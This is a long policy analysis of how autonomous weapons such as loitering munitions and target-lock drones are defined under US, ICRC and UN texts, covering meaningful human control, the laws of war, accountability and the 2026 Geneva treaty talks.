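| Activation | The operator's last necessary act | The start of the attack | No separate condition |
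| Human intervention | A further act by the operator, not just the ability to override | A person's choice of the particular target | An act by someone operating the system |

An FPV drone has no obvious moment of activation, but this rarely affects whether it counts as an autonomous weapon. If launching the drone activates it, the pilot intervenes again by marking a truck ten minutes later. If pressing the lock button activates it, the pilot has already chosen the target. The drone isn't an autonomous weapon in either case. Activation matters more to the ICRC because it holds that the attack begins at that moment, as Sari explains in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026).

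A supervisor who watches a drone and could stop its attack, but takes no action, has not intervened, so a drone with a human on the loop can be an autonomous weapon. So can the interceptors that attack without approval once jamming cuts the link.

The UN wording about loss of life excludes very few drones. A drone that can destroy a truck can also kill the driver, and under the December draft a weapon still counted if a particular use of it only damaged objects. Lundgren and Wood point out that even weapons meant only for equipment can kill people, for instance when debris falls on a town. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, many delegations in 2025, including Brazil, Ireland and Norway, saw no need for the word "lethal", partly because lethality is an effect and not a feature of the weapon.

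### Six cases

The answers below to the question "Is it an autonomous weapon?" assume that the drone has no other mode that its crew has left switched off.

| Case | US directive | Red Cross | UN group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lock held after the link fails | No, semi-autonomous | No | No |
| A lock that slips to another vehicle by mistake | No, semi-autonomous | No | Probably not |
| An operator who approves a software proposal | No, semi-autonomous | No | No |
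| A drone told to hit any tank within a marked square | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A drone sent to a named petrol station that picks the propane tank | Contested, probably semi-autonomous | Contested | Contested, probably yes |
| A Harpy-type munition that seeks radar signals | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the link fails after the pilot has locked the drone onto the rear truck, the software keeps following that truck and nobody can stop the drone. The human is then out of the loop, but the drone still isn't an autonomous weapon under these definitions, because they depend on who selected the target, and the pilot did.

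Some states considered the exemption for human-chosen targets too broad. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the August and September debate, Ireland's delegate called it a loophole. The delegate argued that the operator's assessment of the target becomes less reliable the longer a weapon operates and the farther it travels. When a pilot locks onto a departing truck from 2 km away, the truck can be in a village before the drone reaches it. Ireland backed a Brazilian proposal to tie the exemption to the time and circumstances of the attack.

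Ireland's concern is reasonable but hard to turn into a definition. If a target lock counted as autonomous after 60 seconds, the same drone would change class when the truck it was chasing drove faster. Limiting how long a drone may fly after losing its link would address the concern more directly.

A target lock that slips from the rear truck to the front one is malfunctioning. Lundgren and Wood include the words "if properly functioning" in their own definition so that an autonomous weapon still counts as one when it breaks. The same words mean that a drone doesn't count as an autonomous weapon just because its target lock is faulty.

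The UN text is less clear on this point. The chair recorded that the test is a system's capability, not its intended purpose. A lawyer could argue that a drone meets this test if its target lock slips in one attack out of 20, because it can then hit a truck that nobody chose. But the same argument would apply to a rifle with a bent sight, and nobody would say that the rifle selects targets.

The answer changes if the software is designed to find a substitute when it loses the original truck, because the drone can then select a target, whatever the manufacturer calls it. The technical change can be small. For example, the SPICE-250, a guided bomb made by the Israeli company Rafael, recognises types of target it learned before the strike, and its users set its policy on attacking secondary targets, according to the Lieber Institute.

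The software may find a truck and recommend it as a target, but the drone does not attack until the operator approves. The operator's decision is therefore necessary to the attack, even if the operator looks at the marked target for only half a second. Whether half a second is long enough affects the quality of human control, but not whether the drone counts as an autonomous weapon.

When a weapon is set to attack any tank in a given square, the crew chooses the square, the time and the target profile, and the software selects the tank. Under the chair's understanding, choosing a class of targets in this way doesn't exclude the weapon from the definition.

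The drone is harder to classify if a reconnaissance crew has seen four tanks beside a tree line and draws the square around them. The tanks are then a particular formation, much like the chair's example of a specific group. Under the US directive, the drone would probably be semi-autonomous for the same reason. But if its software can recognize a tank and can't tell one tank from another, it would also attack a fifth tank that drove into the square after the reconnaissance flight.

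Bangladesh's delegate wanted the text to read "a group of specific targets", so that people would have determined each target in the group. The ICRC had suggested the same word order. South Korea's delegate agreed with the chair that the change would be redundant. The text still read "specific group of targets" when the chair recorded his understanding, so the case of the fifth tank remains unresolved. The crew didn't identify it as part of the formation, but the software can't distinguish it from the others.

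In the petrol station case, the answer depends partly on what the planners knew. If they had photographs of three propane tanks at the station and let the software take whichever was easiest to reach, they had chosen a specific group of targets. If they knew only that petrol stations often have propane tanks, they had chosen a place and a class of object. Ukrainian investigators believe that the software picked a tank in the Zaporizhzhia strike, but that doesn't show what the planners knew.

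Under the ICRC's explanation, the answer is mixed, because the planners would know the place to within tens of metres and the time to within a few minutes, but perhaps not the object. Under the UN text, the drone probably counts, because software that can pick a propane tank at this station can probably do so at any other, and the chair said that a system with the capability is included whenever somebody uses it. The exemption for specific groups is a reason not to count it, since the exemption depends on what people determined for this particular attack. The chair asked states to read the sentences consistently, but didn't say which prevails when they conflict.

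The Harpy is widely considered an autonomous weapon, according to Bode and Watts, two researchers who study loitering munitions. Its crew can launch it into an area without knowing where any radar is. It circles, compares the signals it receives with a stored library of enemy air-defence radar signals, and dives at a radar that matches. If the radar stops transmitting, the Harpy breaks off the attack. The weapon finds the particular radar itself, using a library that people built and a threshold they set for how close a match has to be.

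The Harpy is a clear case partly because its targets are distinctive. Few civilian objects emit a signal like an air-defence radar's, whereas many look like an army truck. This makes the Harpy less likely to choose a wrong target, but no person chooses the target. The Harpy also shows that an autonomous weapon needs neither a camera nor modern AI.

### Who chose the tank in the square?

Arguably, humans made this selection, because they decided which square to attack, when to attack it and what should count as a target. The software only found something that matched. Sari describes a reading of "select" that covers both the operator's choice of a target category and the system's discovery of a specific target in that category. On that reading, selection is never fully automated, even in a weapon like the Harpy.

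A calculation makes this view look stronger. If 1,000 vehicles are moving around a district, 20 of them are in the square and 4 of those are tanks, then choosing the square reduces the candidates by a factor of 50, the target profile by a factor of 5, and the software's pick by a factor of 4. The square and the target profile, both set by people, remove 996 of the 1,000 candidates.

The opposing view is that selection means settling on the particular object, time and place. Narrowing four tanks to one determines which crew dies. The calculation also depends on luck. If three of the tanks had left the square an hour earlier, the software would have had nothing to choose between, and people would appear to have made the whole selection, even though they would have known no more about the remaining tank than before.

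Whether the crew chose a particular tank therefore depends on what it knew. If it drew a square around a tank it was watching, it chose that tank, but if it drew the same square because tanks often pass through, it chose only a place and a type of vehicle. If a commander told soldiers to attack any tank they found in that square, most people would say that the soldiers picked the tank.

Sari's example supports the same point, although he stresses how much people contribute. After someone decides that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets, a person or machine still has to decide whether the particular object in front of a sensor is a rocket launcher or an ice-cream van. He wants to keep the UN qualifications because they draw the line at determining the specific target.

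If choosing the area and profile always counted as selecting the target, hardly any weapon would be autonomous, and the definition couldn't help an army decide which drones to restrict. The Harpy wouldn't count, because its users choose the area and people wrote its target library. Only a machine that invented its own target profile would qualify, and Sari notes a widespread assumption that autonomous weapons don't define their own target sets.

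### Landmines

Landmines are a hard case for the view that selection means settling on a particular object. The soldier who buries a mine doesn't choose who steps on it or when, so the mine seems to do the selecting. But selecting normally means choosing between alternatives, and a pressure plate doesn't compare one person with another. Lundgren and Wood accept that landmines meet the usual definition of an autonomous weapon, and see this as one sign that the definition is too broad.

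The UN group dropped the word *identify* from its definition in May 2025 and restored it in December. Requiring a weapon to identify its target might exclude mines, but a pressure plate arguably does identify a target by one feature, its weight. Truck-recognition software uses many more features, but it also triggers an attack when a measurement passes a threshold. To exclude mines this way, states would have to specify how much recognition is enough. A simpler option is to exclude certain types of system later, which the December draft allowed.

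Calling a mine an autonomous weapon stretches the term, but the human-selection view has a worse problem because it gets the facts about mines wrong. If choosing the place and the trigger means choosing the target, then the soldier who laid a mine selected the farmer who steps on it ten years later. The soldier may be responsible for that death, but can't have selected someone they didn't know existed.

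### Homing missiles

A Javelin locked onto a vehicle before launch is easy to classify because the soldier has chosen the vehicle, but missiles that find their target after launch are harder. For example, a pilot might fire an anti-ship missile at a frigate 60 km away. At 250 m/s the missile takes four minutes to arrive, and a ship moving at 10 m/s covers 2.4 km in that time. Near the end of its flight, the missile switches on its own sensor, searches the area and steers towards the ship it finds.

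The missile carries out the pilot's choice if the frigate is alone, but it may head for an oil tanker that has sailed into the search area. The missile therefore seems to select the target only when other ships are nearby, so whether an old and familiar weapon counts as autonomous would change with the shipping traffic. The US directive partly avoids this problem by relying on crews' procedures to keep other ships out of the sensor's view, but the classification then depends partly on how carefully the crew plans the attack.

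A more useful test is whether hitting a different object would be a mistake. It would be if people chose a particular object, but not if they chose only a class that includes the object hit. The pilot chose the frigate, so hitting the tanker is a mistake even if the missile did exactly what its sensor allowed. For the drone in the square, hitting the second tank instead of the first is not a mistake, because its instructions covered both.

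This test works fairly well on the other cases. If a drone's lock slips and it hits another truck, that is a mistake, which shows that the pilot had chosen a particular truck. A Harpy that attacks any of three enemy radars has worked as intended, so nobody chose between them. In the petrol station case, hitting a different station would be a mistake, but hitting the second propane tank at the same station would not. People chose the station and the software chose the tank, so the disagreement is about whether to call the station or the tank the target.

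The test doesn't deal with Ireland's concern about time. A missile that hits the right frigate has carried out the pilot's choice, even if the frigate has begun rescuing survivors from another ship in the meantime.

On balance, the view that selection means choosing the particular object works better for classifying weapons. The human-selection view implies that people chose objects they knew nothing about. The particular-object view does cover some old weapons that few people have in mind when they discuss autonomous drones, but states can exempt those by name.

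### An autonomous mode that nobody uses

A drone might have a target-lock mode that its crews use daily and a second mode, never switched on, in which the software selects targets. Under the wording of the US directive, this drone seems to fit both classes. It is autonomous because it can select targets, but semi-autonomous if the army intends it to attack only targets an operator has selected. It makes more sense to classify the drone by what it can do, since otherwise an army could reclassify its drones by announcing a new intention.

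The UN text avoids most of this ambiguity because its definition depends on what a system is capable of, so a drone with an autonomous mode counts even when the mode is not used. The chair recorded that the group had considered, but not adopted, proposals based on a system's design purpose or primary function. The ICRC's phrase, weapons that "select and engage" targets, describes what a weapon does, so it is easier to read as applying only when the mode is on.

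Lundgren and Wood give a good reason to classify the weapon by its capability. An autonomous drone armed with missiles is still an autonomous weapon when its commander sends it out only for reconnaissance, because the people overseeing it might find an enemy position and switch it to attack during the same flight. Similarly, an FPV crew about to lose its link because of jamming could switch its drone to autonomous attack mid-flight.

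They also distinguish what a weapon is from how someone uses it. If an insurgent uses a self-driving car to ram the gates of a military base, the car has served *as* an autonomous weapon without being one. Conversely, a drone with an autonomous mode can be an autonomous weapon even if a pilot chose the target in every attack it has made, so calling it autonomous doesn't show how any of those attacks happened.

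It is less clear whether a drone's capability should include what it could do after a software update. If so, many drones that now have only target lock might qualify. Counting only what a drone can do with the software on board at launch is more practical. But an army could then wait until the night before an attack to install the update, so inspecting its drones in a warehouse would prove little.

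Manufacturers' statements can also be hard to interpret. Bode and Watts report that Wahid Nawabi, the head of the company that makes the Switchblade, said the technology for a fully autonomous Switchblade mission "pretty much exists today". He could have meant a tested mode that customers haven't bought, or only a set of parts that engineers could combine. Only the tested mode would clearly be a capability of the weapon, and only of Switchblades that have it installed.

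STM advertised the Kargu-2 as having "both autonomous and manual modes" but later denied that it attacks without an operator. Both statements could be true if crews left the autonomous mode off. Bode and Watts concluded in 2023 that armies didn't appear to be using loitering munitions as autonomous weapons, but that some of these munitions seemed to have a latent capability to operate that way. If the Kargu-2's autonomous mode let it select and attack targets, the drone would meet the UN definition even if no crew had ever used that mode.

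## Human control and the laws of war

An army could keep all its drones outside those definitions and still give its pilots very little control. A pilot who approves a software-proposed target after half a second may not have noticed the ambulance beside it. Campaigners and many diplomats therefore ask for "meaningful human control", a phrase the British organisation Article 36 introduced into the debate in 2013. The laws of war don't use the phrase, but they impose duties on people who attack, and a person without much control may be unable to carry out those duties.

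### What makes control meaningful

States haven't agreed on a definition, but three questions cover most of what people mean by the term:

- Does the person understand the target and its surroundings?
- Can they foresee where and when force will fall?
- Can they stop the attack?

To understand the target, a pilot has to know what it is, whose it is and who is next to it. Foresight matters because a person who knows that a drone will hit a certain bend in the road at about 3 a.m. can estimate who will be there without seeing them. The power to stop an attack is useful only to someone who is watching and can tell that something has changed.

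| Arrangement | Understands the target and its surroundings | Foresees where and when | Can stop the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual control | As well as the video allows, until impact | Yes, because the pilot steers | Yes, while the link holds |
| Target lock | When marking it, and later only while the video lasts | Closely for a parked truck, less so for one driving away | If the link holds and the system allows it |
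| Software proposes, operator approves | Only if the operator looks beyond the box | As with target lock | As with target lock |
| Autonomous target selection | Knows the area and the target profile, but not the object | Only within the limits on area and flight time | Only if someone is watching over a working link |

Strength in one form of control can partly make up for weakness in another. A crew that programs a drone to hit a radar on a fenced airfield can't stop it after launch, but knows where it will explode to within metres and when to within minutes, and has good reason to expect no civilians there. Being able to stop an attack makes up less well for not understanding what it will hit. A supervisor watching six drones search a town may be able to stop any of them without knowing what any of them is about to hit.

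A manually flown fibre-optic drone does best on all three questions as long as the fibre is intact, so an army that wants more human control may gain more from improving the control link than from improving the software.

Under the December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS, the people responsible for an autonomous weapon should similarly be able to anticipate and control its effects. They should also be able to deactivate it in time "and/or" it should be able to destroy or neutralise itself, so a drone that nobody can contact could still meet the standard. Self-destruction when the link breaks, as on the Blaze interceptor, ends the attack, but a timer that destroys the drone after an hour does not protect villagers who are standing beside the truck now.

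### Control or judgment

US Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The United States avoids the phrase "meaningful human control", and American officials have argued that an operator can control every function of a weapon and still exercise hardly any judgment, for instance by pressing a button each time it recommends a strike. The experiments on over-reliance suggest this is a real danger.

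Judgment can also come much earlier than control. A commander might study a supply road for a week, confirm that civilians have stopped using it, and send a drone to attack any tanker truck it finds there between midnight and 2 a.m. The commander has exercised a good deal of judgment, and an American military lawyer could reasonably call it appropriate. But nobody can stop the drone if a tanker carrying drinking water to a village takes the road that night. This is a serious defect if the standard is control, but it may be one consideration among several if the standard is judgment.

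The UN expert group also discussed wording. Its December draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", while the text before delegates in September 2026 referred to "control and human judgment", which attaches "human" only to judgment. Read literally, the later wording might let a state claim that software provides the control by keeping a drone inside a marked area. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to attach "human" to both words. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece also preferred the earlier wording but accepted the change because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control.

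In another United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate said that neither word creates a new legal standard or requires constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. Turkey has a good point about constant control, since an artillery shell would fail such a requirement, as would target lock whenever jamming cut the link. But if the words add nothing to existing law, they can't settle whether the commander with the empty road has done enough.

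### Brochures for 24 loitering munitions

It is harder to find out whether control has weakened in practice. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) catalogued 24 loitering munitions that at least 16 states had acquired. It used public material to record which functions each weapon automated, and included case studies of the wars in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine.

They concluded that automation already appeared to have reduced the quality of human control over certain weapons, even though most makers advertised a human in the loop. Operators might still approve each strike but know too little about the scene to question the weapon's suggestion, which would make their control "more nominal than meaningful".

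Part of the argument rests on how the weapons had changed since the Harpy, which attacked only radars. Of the 24 munitions, 14 had target profiles that included people, and makers advertised 18 for use in populated areas. The types meant to attack people or armoured vehicles could fly for 15 minutes to 6 hours and had ranges of 5 to 50 km. A munition with a 50 km range can reach any point in a circle of about 7,850 square kilometres, a hundred times the area for a 5 km range. Bode and Watts argue that force could be used anywhere in that circle because the target is unclear at launch.

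A large search area does not by itself mean that the operator lacks control. A pilot who manually flies a drone in search of supply trucks doesn't know at launch which truck it will hit, but still has control because the pilot sees the truck before choosing it. A large search area weakens control when nobody looks at the target after launch, or when the operator looks too briefly to notice what else is there.

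A brochure can show that a maker offers a function, but not whether crews switch it on, how long an operator looks before approving a strike, or how often an operator refuses. Bode and Watts acknowledge that much of their information comes from a small number of sources, often connected with the manufacturers, who have commercial reasons for what they publish. They also point out that advertisements show operators in calm, tidy surroundings, while soldiers who launch small munitions from a canister are often close to the fighting. Their finding about the quality of control is therefore mainly an inference from how the weapons work, and nobody measured the control operators had before and after automation.

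The researchers produced the study with Article 36 and recommended a binding treaty, so they weren't neutral about its policy implications. That doesn't make the catalogue wrong, and it is public, so other researchers can check it.

The study now mainly describes the period before cheap guidance modules. It found references to AI for only two of the 24 weapons, the Lancet-3 and the Kargu-2. Later work, such as CSIS's interviews and The New York Times' reporting on Bumblebee crews, draws more directly on operators' accounts. These accounts include some details that brochures omit, but they come from crews that agreed to talk, and they don't count how often operators rejected a target.

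### What the law asks of an attacker

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that binds both Russia and Ukraine. Some states, including the United States and Turkey, haven't joined it, though the United States accepts much of it as customary law. Three of its duties matter most for drone crews.

Under the principle of distinction, attackers may aim only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. If they are unsure whether a person is a civilian, they must treat that person as one.

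The proportionality rule prohibits attackers from going ahead if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. It doesn't forbid every attack that will kill a civilian.

*Precautions.* Attackers must do everything feasible to check that the target is military, and must choose weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or has special legal protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

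A tank is military by its nature, while a van or a bus is military only as long as soldiers use it. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers, then returns to ordinary service before a weapon strikes it. Distinction is fairly manageable for an operator who watches the bus and can see who gets on. Software that attacks whatever matches the profile "bus" can identify the vehicle correctly without detecting whether the soldiers have left.

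Bode and Watts warn that as software gets better at recognising military vehicles, armies have more reason to hide among objects that confuse the software, which are common in towns. Better recognition on open roads could therefore push fighting into towns, where distinction is hardest.

Proportionality is difficult for software to assess because it requires weighing expected civilian harm against military advantage, which are very different things. Software might count the people near a truck, but the truck's military value may depend on whether it carries shells for an imminent assault or laundry. The UN human rights office has questioned whether machines can make such assessments, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). People can make part of the assessment before launch, for instance by deciding that fuel tankers are worth attacking on a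 road without houses, but they have to rely on conditions there not changing.

The duty to cancel an attack is easy to apply while the link to the drone works. If the pilot sees villagers climb out of the targeted truck, it is apparent that the attack would be unlawful, and the pilot must turn the drone away. After the link fails, the pilot can no longer see such changes. The law doesn't require the impossible. An artillery crew, for example, may lawfully fire shells that it can't recall.

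Losing the link therefore doesn't alone make an attack unlawful. But crews know that jamming often cuts the link near the target, so they have to plan for it. Feasible precautions may include using a fibre-optic drone, if one is available and would work equally well, or waiting until a truck has left a village. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including the military ones, so a crew with no fibre-optic drones left doesn't have to give up every attack.

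### A soldier surrenders after the link fails

Suppose a pilot has locked a drone onto an enemy soldier walking along a track. Jamming then cuts the pilot's link to the drone. Five seconds later the soldier hears the drone, throws down his rifle and raises his hands, and the drone kills him.

The rule that protects surrendering soldiers forbids attacking anyone whom the attacker recognises, or should recognise in the circumstances, as out of the fight. In this case, the soldier was a lawful target when the pilot marked him, and the pilot couldn't see what the soldier did next. The pilot has probably broken no rule, even though the soldier did what the law requires of someone who surrenders.

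If a targeted soldier raises his hands while the video still works, the law requires the pilot to abort. If the drone has no way to abort after locking onto him, the pilot can't obey the law even with a perfect link. Developers may be unable to prevent jamming, but they decide whether to include an abort command.

With target lock, the operator can miss a soldier's surrender only between the loss of the video and the impact, which may be a few seconds or perhaps a minute. A drone that selects its own targets, if its target profile includes people, can attack a soldier who surrendered an hour before it arrived or who has been lying wounded since the morning. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which using autonomous weapons against people wouldn't create a significant risk of such violations.

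The ICRC also refers to the ban on denying quarter, which forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. If drones that attack any human figure search a trench line in relays all day, soldiers there may never have a moment when surrender would save them. Soldiers can't surrender to an artillery barrage either, and barrages aren't banned, but they can give themselves up when the shelling stops. A commander could avoid the problem with drones by restricting them to vehicles, although most vehicles have people in them.

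### A villager walks up to the truck

If the target is the parked rear truck and a villager walks up to it after the link is lost, the pilot's legal responsibility depends on what the pilot could reasonably have expected when deciding to attack, not on who turned out to be there. The villager's death may be an accident if the truck stood alone in a field, but the pilot should have expected people to come if it was parked outside a bakery at eight in the morning.

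A simple calculation shows how much the delay matters. Suppose people come within reach of the blast at random, once every ten minutes on average. The chance that at least one person arrives after the last look is:

- 3 per cent if the drone hits 20 seconds later;
- 12 per cent if it hits 80 seconds later;
- 70 per cent if it hits 12 minutes later, as in a flight of 20 km without a link.

Anyone who sends a drone on a long flight without a link to its operator has to treat the presence of a bystander as likely. A larger blast also puts bystanders at risk farther from the target. Bode and Watts note that makers reportedly offer the Lancet-3 and the Kargu-2 with thermobaric warheads, which have a larger blast than ordinary explosives of the same weight.

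An attack can be lawful even when a bystander is expected to be there. A lawyer might accept the risk to one villager if the truck carried missiles, but reject it if the truck was empty. A pilot using target lock has at least seen the place and can weigh that risk for one truck, while a commander using autonomous selection has to weigh it beforehand for every place in the search area, including the bakery. Narrow limits on the area and the hours make the commander's estimate much more credible.

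### Who answers for the wrong truck?

If the drone hits the front truck and kills a farmer, the operator, the commander, the developer and the state they work for may have to answer for it. Each one's share of the responsibility depends on why the drone hit that truck.

It is a war crime if the operator saw that the driver was a farmer and marked the truck anyway, but not if the operator made an honest and reasonable mistake. The law is less clear when the operator approved the software's proposal without really looking, because war crimes generally require intent and lawyers dispute how far recklessness is enough. It would also matter whether the army had trained the operator to distrust the green square, and whether the screen showed anything else.

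The commander is responsible for unlawful orders, and for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates that the commander knew or should have known about. When the weapon selects its own target, more of the responsibility moves to the commander, because no subordinate chose the specific target. The person who set the area, hours and target profile made the last human decision.

A *developer* who knew that the target lock often slipped and told the army otherwise may be more to blame than anyone in the field. But developers are usually criminally liable only if they knowingly helped someone commit a crime, and a farmer's family would struggle greatly to sue a foreign arms maker in wartime.

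A state is responsible for violations by its armed forces, no matter which of its people was at fault. The December draft affirms that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine, and requires states to have effective ways to investigate incidents. But a state can pay compensation without any person facing consequences, and Russia didn't answer UN investigators' questions about its drone attacks.

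Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. This is too strong for states, because a state is responsible for an unlawful attack however little its operators controlled the weapon. The claim is more convincing for individuals, because a court can convict someone of deliberately attacking a civilian only if that person knew about the civilian. When the weapon selects the target, there may be no such person. Writers often call this a responsibility gap.

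Ordinary weapons leave such gaps too. When a faulty shell hits a house, it may be that nobody committed a crime. But with recognition software, a commander can sometimes predict roughly how many errors there will be. On the road with 10 military vehicles among 200, about half of the software's picks were civilian. If a commander who knows this sends 20 drones there to choose their own targets, and each hits a vehicle, about 10 will hit civilian ones. The commander doesn't know which civilian vehicles will be hit, but can hardly call those hits accidental, and a court might well consider the whole operation an indiscriminate attack.

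That reasoning works only if someone has measured the error rate and told the commander. If an army never tests its software on civilian traffic, its commanders can claim they did not know how often it makes mistakes. Requiring armies to test the software and record each attack may therefore improve accountability more than another declaration that humans are responsible.

### Full control over the drones at Kherson

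Some operators who fully control their drones use them to commit crimes. The UN Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, appointed by the Human Rights Council, concluded in *They are hunting us* (2025) that Russian drone operators had systematically attacked civilians around Kherson, a city in southern Ukraine, since July 2024. The operators flew the drones from the opposite bank of the Dnipro river. Most of the drones dropped explosives and could return, but some were one-way attack drones.

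The commission interviewed 91 people from the area and examined more than 300 videos, 124 of which it matched to exact locations. The attacks hit people on foot, on bicycles and in cars, as well as ambulances. In January 2025, two drones approached a 47-year-old woman who was walking her dog. She tried to hide under a bush, but they dropped explosives on either side of her, leaving her with concussion and shrapnel wounds. By May 2025 the attacks had killed almost 150 civilians, according to official Ukrainian sources.

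The operators attacked even though they could see their victims clearly on live video. The commission found that the attacks amounted to war crimes and murder as a crime against humanity, and that their main purpose was to spread terror. In October, the UN's *Report of the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine* (2025) extended the findings to an area stretching more than 300 km along the river and the adjoining gulf. Local authorities there counted over 200 civilians killed and over 2,000 injured since July 2024. The commission added the crime of forcible transfer because the attacks had driven thousands of people from their homes.

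The evidence of intent is unusually strong because much of it came from Russian Telegram channels that the commission linked to the units involved. The people running those channels chose which videos to post, so the videos don't show what share of all Russian drone attacks hit civilians. The commission couldn't reach a conclusion on Russian allegations of similar Ukrainian attacks because Russia gave it no access to the places concerned. Its findings therefore don't allow a comparison between the two armies.

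These operators would pass all three tests of meaningful control, because they understood whom they were attacking, knew where the explosive would fall and could have stopped. A sceptic could conclude that the debate about control distracts from what matters, which is whether an army wants to obey the law.

Supporters of human control usually say that it is necessary but not sufficient for a lawful attack. The attacks in Kherson prove that it isn't sufficient, but they aren't evidence that it is necessary. If "control" means that a person approves each target, a lawful attack doesn't always require it. For example, a navy could probably use a Harpy-type weapon lawfully against warships' radars in an empty stretch of sea. The case for requiring control is much stronger near civilians, because a pilot who wants to spare them must be able to see them and turn the drone away, which is impossible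 once the link is lost.

Human control also leaves evidence of intent. The commission wrote that the live cameras left "no doubt about the knowledge and intent of the perpetrators", and it identified several drone units, their operators and associated commanders. After the petrol station strike in Zaporizhzhia, by contrast, investigators had to work out from wreckage and code whether anyone had chosen the target. Murder would have been considerably harder to prove in Kherson if the operators had sent out drones without video links.

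Removing the pilots would not have protected anyone in Kherson. A post on one of the channels declared that any movement inside a marked "red zone" was a target. Someone could fairly easily turn that rule into a search area and a target profile for autonomous drones. This would remove the chance, however small, that a pilot would refuse, and the number of attacks would no longer depend on how many pilots were available.

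### Could software be more accurate?

Defenders of autonomy can point to human crimes, but their better argument is that software doesn't get tired, frightened or vengeful, and might make fewer honest mistakes than a pilot who has been awake for 20 hours. If so, insisting on human control could lead to more civilian deaths.

"Accurate" can mean that a drone hits what it aims at, or that it aims at the right thing. The evidence for terminal guidance is about the first. Suppose pilots mark the wrong vehicle one time in 20, and guidance raises hits from 40 to 70 in every 100 launches. Hits on the right vehicles rise from 38 to 66.5, and hits on the wrong ones from 2 to 3.5. The benefits are that fewer drones come down in random places and the army needs fewer launches to destroy the same number of trucks. But one hit in 20 still kills the wrong people, because guidance doesn't correct the pilot's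 choice.

Bode and Watts accept that small loitering munitions can be more precise than older unguided weapons. They warn that manufacturers have a commercial interest in presenting automation as a source of precision, and that a weapon whose target nobody knows in advance may still have indiscriminate effects. Their warning is a reason to ask for tests, but it isn't evidence that software chooses targets worse than people do.

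A fair test would show crews, software, and crews assisted by software the same footage of roads with a realistic mix of civilian and military traffic, then count how often each picked a civilian vehicle as a target. The footage should include surrendering and wounded soldiers, ambulances, and vans that soldiers had just left. Software could plausibly do better than crews at recognising tanks at a distance, but worse at almost everything that depends on what people are doing. Even if software did better overall, the result would apply only to roads like those in the footage.

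Software could also make attacks more careful without choosing targets. A target-lock drone that has lost its link could keep checking its own video and steer into open ground if it detected an ambulance or a group of people beside the truck. This would give the villager some protection in the seconds when no person can help, and the army would usually lose only a drone to a false alarm. An enemy could exploit the function by parking trucks next to civilians, which is illegal but does happen. The people who set the red zone at Kherson could also leave it off.

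## Rules that states have adopted or proposed

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The general laws of war apply to them, and states have argued for more than ten years about whether those laws are enough. By late November 2026, states had agreed on a description of these weapons and a list of principles, but not on any new binding limit.

| Text | Date | How it passed | What it binds |
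|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09, current version | January 2023 | Defense Department order | The department only |
| UN expert group's "elements of an instrument" | 4 September 2026 | Consensus | Nobody |
| Resolution in the General Assembly's First Committee | October 2026 | 163 states in support | Nobody |
| Review conference mandate | 21 November 2026 | Consensus | States must hold two more years of talks |

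### The talks in Geneva and New York

The expert group met for 30 days over three years to draft provisions that a future agreement might contain. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair told a preparatory meeting in September that these provisions describe the weapons, confirm that the laws of war apply, require "control and human judgment", and cover risk reduction and accountability.

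Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that before states reached consensus, some of them, including Russia and the United States, insisted on weakening widely supported provisions. The final version no longer mentions design and development, or predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Austria's delegate complained at the September meeting that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. Panama's delegate regretted the loss of practical guidance on how to apply human judgment and control.

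For attack drones, the most serious loss may be traceability, the ability to reconstruct why a weapon attacked a particular target. Investigators could not fully do this after the petrol station strike in Zaporizhzhia.

In October the First Committee, where all UN members discuss disarmament, approved a resolution on autonomous weapons that the ICRC described as a call by 163 states to negotiate an instrument. Support for such resolutions has barely changed since the first one in 2023, with the three earlier ones receiving 164, 161 and 156 votes in favour in the committee. The first mainly asked the Secretary-General for a report, but the requests have since become more demanding. The United States voted for the first two resolutions and against the third. General Assembly resolutions on weapons are non-binding recommendations.

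The review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons then met in Geneva for five days. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted states to negotiate a binding treaty within one year. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters, says around 100 countries supported binding rules on a short timetable, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The talks on a treaty mandate collapsed just before 5 a.m. on 21 November after an all-night session failed to overcome Russian objections, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays the Guardian.

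The conference's president told reporters that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The mandate instead asks states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument. The expert group can also recommend whether the result should be a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said this left a binding treaty possible. An opponent also has two chances to block such a treaty, because states need consensus first on the text and then on its legal status.

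A majority is therefore of limited use in Geneva. By September, 70 of the convention's 128 parties had said they were ready to negotiate, up from the 66 that Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted in August. The convention's record is also discouraging, since its last protocols restricting weapons date from 1995 and 1996. A 2003 protocol dealt with clearing unexploded munitions.

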